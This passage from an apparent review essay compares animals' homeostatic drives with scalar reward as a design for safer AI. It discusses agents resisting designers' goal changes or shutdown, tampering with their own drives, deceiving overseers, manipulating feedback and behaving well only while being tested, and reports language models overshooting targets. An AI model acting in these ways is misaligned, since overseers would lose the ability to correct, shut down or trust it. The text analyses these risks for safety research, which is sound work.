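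The sea slug does not eat while laying eggs because a hormone limits what it can do. This behavior therefore does not show whether the slug ranks eggs strictly above food. A slug that learned from a single reward could have the same reflex. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves think that goals which allow no trade-offs may be less common in practice.

### Grass and grasshoppers

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that living things violate completeness. They hold that an animal's ultimate goal is to persist long enough to reproduce, and that evolution keeps producing new ways to do this without converging on a best one. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, but in such different ways that neither is better than the other. They conclude that this goal has no complete ordering and that no scalar reward can represent it.

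The argument depends on confusing a ranking of organisms with an organism's ranking of outcomes. Completeness requires that a grasshopper can compare two things that might happen to it, such as finding a leaf and escaping a bird, not that anyone can compare the grasshopper with grass. Evolution also has no preferences that could be incomplete. Hamidi and Deacon agree that evolution has no purposes, and elsewhere in the paper they use this point to argue that evolution alone cannot explain agency.

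They also describe survival as a minimal criterion, which an organism either meets or fails, and connect this with the economist Herbert Simon's idea that organisms settle for good enough instead of maximizing. But such a criterion still ranks all outcomes. Those that meet it are tied with each other and rank above those that fail, which are also tied. Bowling and colleagues count a tie as a judgement, which is different from having no preference. A reward of 1 for meeting the criterion and 0 for failing would express this ranking, and an agent that maximized that reward would seek the best chance of surviving.

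The argument would be stronger if something like evolution happened inside a single brain. Hamidi and Deacon discuss theories in which patterns of neural activity copy themselves, vary and compete during an animal's lifetime. They suggest that these patterns could include reward functions. An animal that kept generating new goals in this way might have no settled way to compare them. But they describe their account as largely conceptual and do not show that any animal's preferences are incomplete.

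An experimenter could look for incomplete preferences by improving one option slightly. If an animal is indifferent between a meal and a drink, a little more food should tip it towards the meal, whereas an animal that cannot compare them may remain undecided. Richman and colleagues' mice tended to repeat their last choice, which could hide a small preference and make them seem unable to compare the options.

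## 2024 to 2026: several bounded drives as a design for safe AI

Some AI safety researchers think designers should copy the way animals regulate their needs. An agent with a set point would gain nothing from acquiring more of something beyond that point, and several drives would restrain one another. An agent could have a single goal with a limit or many goals without limits, so each feature needs its own justification.

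### The pebble collector

Silver and colleagues gave the hopeful example of a pebble collector that might end up building a company to get more pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues think it resembles the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. The pebble collector also never has enough pebbles, so it has a reason to control anyone or anything that could supply more.

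Smaller harms could arise in the same way. Vamplew and colleagues describe software agents that store and trade green energy for households. If an agent is rewarded for lowering its owner's bill, it might learn to bluff in the bidding or manipulate the market.

One proposal for safer AI is to give agents several objectives, including safety and ethics. Adding objectives does not by itself remove the danger, which comes from rewards that have no limit. An agent with one reward for pebbles and another for paperclips would seek as many as possible of both. A single reward that stopped rising at 100 pebbles would be safer.

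Vamplew and colleagues make a better case for several objectives when they discuss human oversight. In their design, the agent first learns a good policy for every way of weighing its objectives. An overseer picks one policy, reviews the results and can switch to another without retraining the agent. When something goes wrong, the agent can report which objective it sacrificed for another. It can also recognize a trade-off it has never met, such as one caused by a parrot loose in an automated factory, and hand the decision to a person or shut down. These features help only with objectives that the designers thought to include. Vamplew and colleagues also admit that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers and that their approach does not guarantee control over such an agent.

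### Enough pebbles

A set point supplies the missing limit. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that bounded goals lower the stakes of optimization and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions. Suppose the pebble collector has a target of 100 and receives a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the target. Going from 90 pebbles to 100 reduces the penalty from 100 to 0, but the 101st pebble raises it to 1, so the collector has no use for a company that would gather more.

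An agent with a bounded goal may still gain from being more certain that it has met the goal. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for having exactly 100 pebbles, and is 99 per cent sure of its count. A counting machine would make it 99.9 per cent sure, and a second machine 99.99 per cent. The machines add 0.009 and 0.0009 to its expected reward, and each further machine would add a smaller amount, but never zero. An agent with no other goal would keep building them. It would also guard its pebbles against floods, thieves and anyone who might switch it off.

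A second drive can stop this. If the agent also receives a penalty of 0.001 for the effort of building each machine, it builds one and no more. But the penalty has to include everything people would mind losing, since a plan that harmed people with little effort would otherwise receive only a small penalty.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes another approach. In the simplest version, the agent has to make the expected value of some variable equal a target. If the target is 100 pebbles, a coin toss between 0 and 200 meets it as well as a guaranteed 100, so the agent gains nothing by making the outcome more certain. This would be a poor rule for regulating a body, because an animal whose temperature averaged 37°C by alternating between 17°C and 57°C would die.

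A broad target range is a possible compromise, because an agent near the middle of the range has little to gain from precision. Millidge, who proposed the reward bases model, suggests something similar in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*. An agent with an easily satisfied goal also has less reason to seek power.

Keeping a variable within a range doesn't help if the range is wrong. A machine set to the wrong blood sugar level will reliably hold a patient there, and will counteract a nurse's correction as it would any other disturbance. The damage is at least limited to one patient, whereas the pebble collector can do unlimited damage.

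### Drives that restrain one another

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) call an animal's goals proxies for evolutionary fitness. Proxy failure occurs when an agent pursues an approximation of a target so efficiently that it harms the target. They argue that diversity is a central defence against it. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking, mating and other goals, and they compare the striatum to a "parliament" that arbitrates between goals. Each goal serves fitness better when balanced with the others than when pursued to excess.

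This is plausible when the proxies have different faults. Sweetness is a good sign of calories but a bad sign of when to stop eating, and a full stomach can correct for that. Diversity doesn't help when the proxies share a fault. A delivery robot might keep its speed, battery charge and parcel load at their target levels while blocking a fire exit, because none of its drives measures that harm. The commentary is short and relies on analogies ranging from genes to human societies, so it gives designers little guidance on which drives to include.

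Designers also need a rule for combining the drives. With a weighted sum, a large gain on one objective can offset a serious loss on another. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) starts from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Strict maximin ranks options only by the objective that does worst, while a soft version gives that objective extra weight without ignoring the rest.

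A simple rule of this kind scores a gain of x as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x as −(eˣ − 1), then adds the scores. Suppose one plan gains 10 on comfort and loses 3 on safety, while another gains 2 on each. The first plan has the higher plain sum, 7 against 4. Under this rule, the first plan scores 2.4 − 19.1 = −16.7 and the second scores 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2.

The rule still combines the objectives into a single number, so it is a form of scalar reward, not an alternative to it. It also gives very large weight to any objective that is doing badly. Improving one objective from −10 to −9.9 is worth about 2,100 points, whereas raising another from 0 to 100 is worth 4.6. An agent could therefore neglect its other objectives to make tiny gains on one it can barely improve.

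### Changing a learner's goals from outside

Millidge also notes that an animal gets hungry, eats and loses interest in food because feedback loops raise and lower the importance of each goal. Simple circuits in the hypothalamus control many of these loops, yet they redirect the rest of the brain, which is far larger and more capable. Insects have such loops too, so Millidge thinks the underlying algorithm must be simple.

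If so, engineers might be able to do the same with artificial agents. They could correct a reward that turned out to be wrong, limit how hard an agent pursues its goal, or stop it from acting when it is unsure of the reward. The agent would need to learn a separate value for each goal, as in the reward bases model, so that new weights take effect without retraining. Millidge cites the rats that suddenly sought out the salt lever as evidence that brains can reweight goals in this way.

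A rat, however, cannot adjust its own hypothalamus. People find ways to circumvent theirs. Millidge gives the example of bulimia, in which a person eats to relieve hunger and then vomits to avoid absorbing the calories. Millidge also suspects that many people would remove their feedback loops if they could, to enjoy pleasure without building up a tolerance.

Rewarding an agent for drive reduction gives it an incentive for such tampering. Suppose an agent's drive is twice the square of its deficit. If it is 3 units short, its drive is 18, and meeting the need earns a reward of 18. It would earn the same reward by changing the weight from 2 to 0, or by moving the set point to the agent's present state.

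An agent that judged the future by its present settings would gain nothing from tampering with them, but it would have a reason to resist its designers. If its target is 100 pebbles and the designers plan to lower it to 50, the agent foresees holding only 50 pebbles, which carries a penalty of 2,500 under its present settings. Animals do not show how to escape this dilemma, because few of them can foresee or prevent a change in their own drives.

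### Tests with food, water and gold

Pihlakas built grid worlds to test whether agents could handle bounded goals. The agents moved around an area of 5 × 5 squares. In one test more food was always better, and in others the agent lost points for having too little or too much food or water. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) each trained for about a million steps, with three network designs and 100 trials per design. The language model GPT-4o mini had one trial per test and could learn only from its message history. The table gives average scores on maps that changed between episodes, using the best network design for each algorithm.

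| Agent | Unlimited food | Food with limits | Food and water with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 | −184.48 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 | −184.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

The hand-written rules did well, so the tasks were possible. A2C scored so little with unlimited food that it had probably failed to learn to find any. That explanation does not fit DQN or GPT-4o mini, which were excellent at collecting food until it had limits. Even when the map stayed the same throughout, the best learner scored only −72.91 on food with limits. The averages do not show whether the agents ate too much or too little.

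These results are a warning that putting limits into a reward does not make an agent respect them. However, the three standard algorithms learn from a single combined reward, so the results are not a fair test of separate drives.

Even the hand-written agent did badly in a further test, in which food grew back slowly if the agent left too little of it. It scored 0.64, against 9.04 for the random agent, which took so long to find food that the food spread across the map. The hand-written agent had rules for hunger but did too little to conserve its food supply.

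### Language models that overshoot

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map. At each of 100 steps, a language model chose how much to add to each of two independent variables, and random changes then moved both up or down. Each variable had a target of 100. The model earned a point for every unit it added. When a variable was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of the deviation. It saw the rewards for each variable separately, along with the full history. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each had ten trials.

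Both models handled a single variable well. With two variables, some runs began sensibly and then failed badly. By step 31 of one run, GPT-4o mini had let the second variable rise 309 units above its target. It then added 20 units, then 25, 30 and 35, and kept increasing the amount with only brief interruptions. At step 99 it added 325 units, which earned 325 points and brought a penalty of about 110,000. The variable finished 10,978 units above its target.

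The model was not optimizing the reward it had, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such behaviour to a runaway optimizer. Another of their explanations, that the model was continuing a pattern in its earlier answers, seems more likely for this run. Other runs were less regular. In one, the second variable drifted in uneven steps to 227 units above its target.

In another test, the model collected two goods with diminishing returns, starting from totals of 110 and 120, with a limit of 10 units per step. The reward for each good was the rise in the base-1.01 logarithm of its total. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort at first, but from step 11 it put everything into the first good and finished with 1,076 and 154. This earned about 254 points, when an even finish of 615 each would have earned about 337. The model also incurred a growing penalty for imbalance. A hint about balance in the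 instructions improved the results, but some runs still failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that once a model had switched to such behaviour, it usually did not recover.

*BioBlue* gives selected examples without overall failure rates, and it tested two small models from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how often a leading model in 2026 would fail. The experiment described bounded goals to the models but did not train them on these rewards. It shows that description alone may not be enough to keep a model within such goals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that models neglect one objective because developers add up rewards during training, and they propose using rewards with diminishing returns or set points instead. Training two copies of the same model, one each way, would test this.

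### Sharing another agent's hunger

A drive could also respond to another agent's needs. Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* with two simulated agents, only one of which could reach food. In the simplest version, each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10 per cent chance of falling to low at each step. The agent with the food could eat it or pass it to its partner. The episode ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row.

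An agent that regulated only its own energy almost never passed food, and it made no difference if it could see that its partner was starving. It began to share when the experimenters added half of the partner's drive to its own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

In a second world, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the other. Each drive was the square of the energy deficit, so with a weight of 0.5, giving the partner the next bite is worth more than eating it once the partner's deficit is about twice the agent's own. Yoshida and Man also made this task harder by hiding the partner's energy level. The agent saw only an outward "expression" of five numbers, and learned to interpret it by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. Agents that only observed their partner kept the pair alive for about 350 steps, compared with about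 2,150 for agents that only had coupled drives and up to 2,812 for agents with both.

The experiment separates knowing about a need from having a motive to meet it. That matters for AI because a model may understand human welfare well without acting on it. But the coupling is one more term in a single reward, and the experimenters chose its weight and set point. Reading expressions this way also assumes that both agents have the same kind of body. An artificial agent that judged people's welfare by their faces might find it easier to make them smile than to meet their needs.

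Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, go further and propose making agents vulnerable and mortal. They argue that an agent that can suffer permanent damage would learn to avoid irreversible actions and would have a reason to protect others whose help it might need.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. If it receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives and has a discount factor of 0.99, its total discounted future reward is 100, so it benefits from resisting whenever doing so reduces its reward by less than 100. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous than a vulnerable one. They do not test this claim, and their argument for mutual care is weakest for the most dangerous agents, because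 a sufficiently powerful agent might no longer need anyone's help.

### When the set point moves

Animals have many bounded drives but still overeat and become addicted. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe addiction as a system stuck on one goal. In 2017, Keramati, Gutkin and three co-authors used a homeostatic model of cocaine addiction to suggest how this could happen without any part of the system breaking down.

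In the model, cocaine quickly corrects a deviation in the animal's internal state, so taking it is rewarding in the same way as eating when hungry. Repeated use also causes a slow, lasting shift in the set point. Suppose the set point is 10, the animal's state has fallen to 4, and each dose raises that state by 2. The animal needs three doses to reach the set point. If months of use move the set point to 14, it needs five doses from the same state. This shift explains why rats with long daily access to cocaine take more and more of it, even though they are always reducing a deviation, as a regulator should.

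The other drives may be little help when one is corrupted. With Keramati and Gutkin's original drive function (n = 4 and m = 2), one unit of food gives a reward of 5 to an animal that is only short of food, by three units, but 0.9 if the animal is also six units short of the drug. A corrupted need can therefore suppress the others through the same interaction that gives an urgent need priority.

The moving set point is the most awkward problem for designers. Millidge values feedback loops because outsiders can use them to change an agent's goals, but cocaine also changes a rat's goals from outside. Fixed set points would make this kind of corruption harder, but they would also make it harder for people to correct an agent's goals.

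### Many signals, one number

Silver and Sutton, the leading advocates of scalar reward, have moved some way towards the animal model. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they propose that agents should learn from signals they can measure in the world, such as health data, exam results, profits or energy use. A neural network would combine the signals relevant to the user's goal into a single reward. If the user wanted to get fitter, for example, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's feedback would then adjust the network.

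This resembles a drive function, although Silver and Sutton do not require set points. They respond to the paperclip maximizer problem by suggesting that the reward could change when people show concern, before the machine has used up the Earth's resources. Vamplew and colleagues also want people to review and adjust an agent's goals. Both plans depend on people noticing the harm in time, and on the agent not learning to manipulate their feedback.

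Companies publish few details of the rewards behind their newest models, but the public accounts mostly describe adding separate rewards together. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that Anthropic's early work on assistants used a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek trained the first version of R1, its reasoning model of early 2025, on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for the right format. It later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the answers easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

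Adding rewards together can cause problems outside safety too. *DrugR* (2026) describes a language model for improving drug molecules, with three objectives for its reasoning and three for the molecule it proposes. Simply combining them let the objectives that improved fastest overwhelm slower but equally important ones. The training method corrects this by giving extra weight to attempts that no other attempt beat on every objective, while keeping the proportions between the rewards the same.

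Despite such problems, reward training has helped to produce models that by late 2026 could solve famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single combined reward is evidently enough to train very capable systems. This supports the reward-is-enough hypothesis less strongly, because the models had first learned to predict vast amounts of human text. Testing whether separate rewards would work better or worse would require training an otherwise identical model on them.

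These abilities also do not show what goals the models have. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the objective that designers train a system on from the one it may come to pursue. The distinction also applies to bounded rewards. Suppose designers train an agent to hold 100 pebbles, on beaches that never have more than 80. An agent that seeks 100 and an agent that seeks as many as possible will behave identically and earn the same reward. Offering the trained agent 200 pebbles would show which goal it has, unless an agent that seeks as many as possible recognized the test and stopped at 100 until the test was over.
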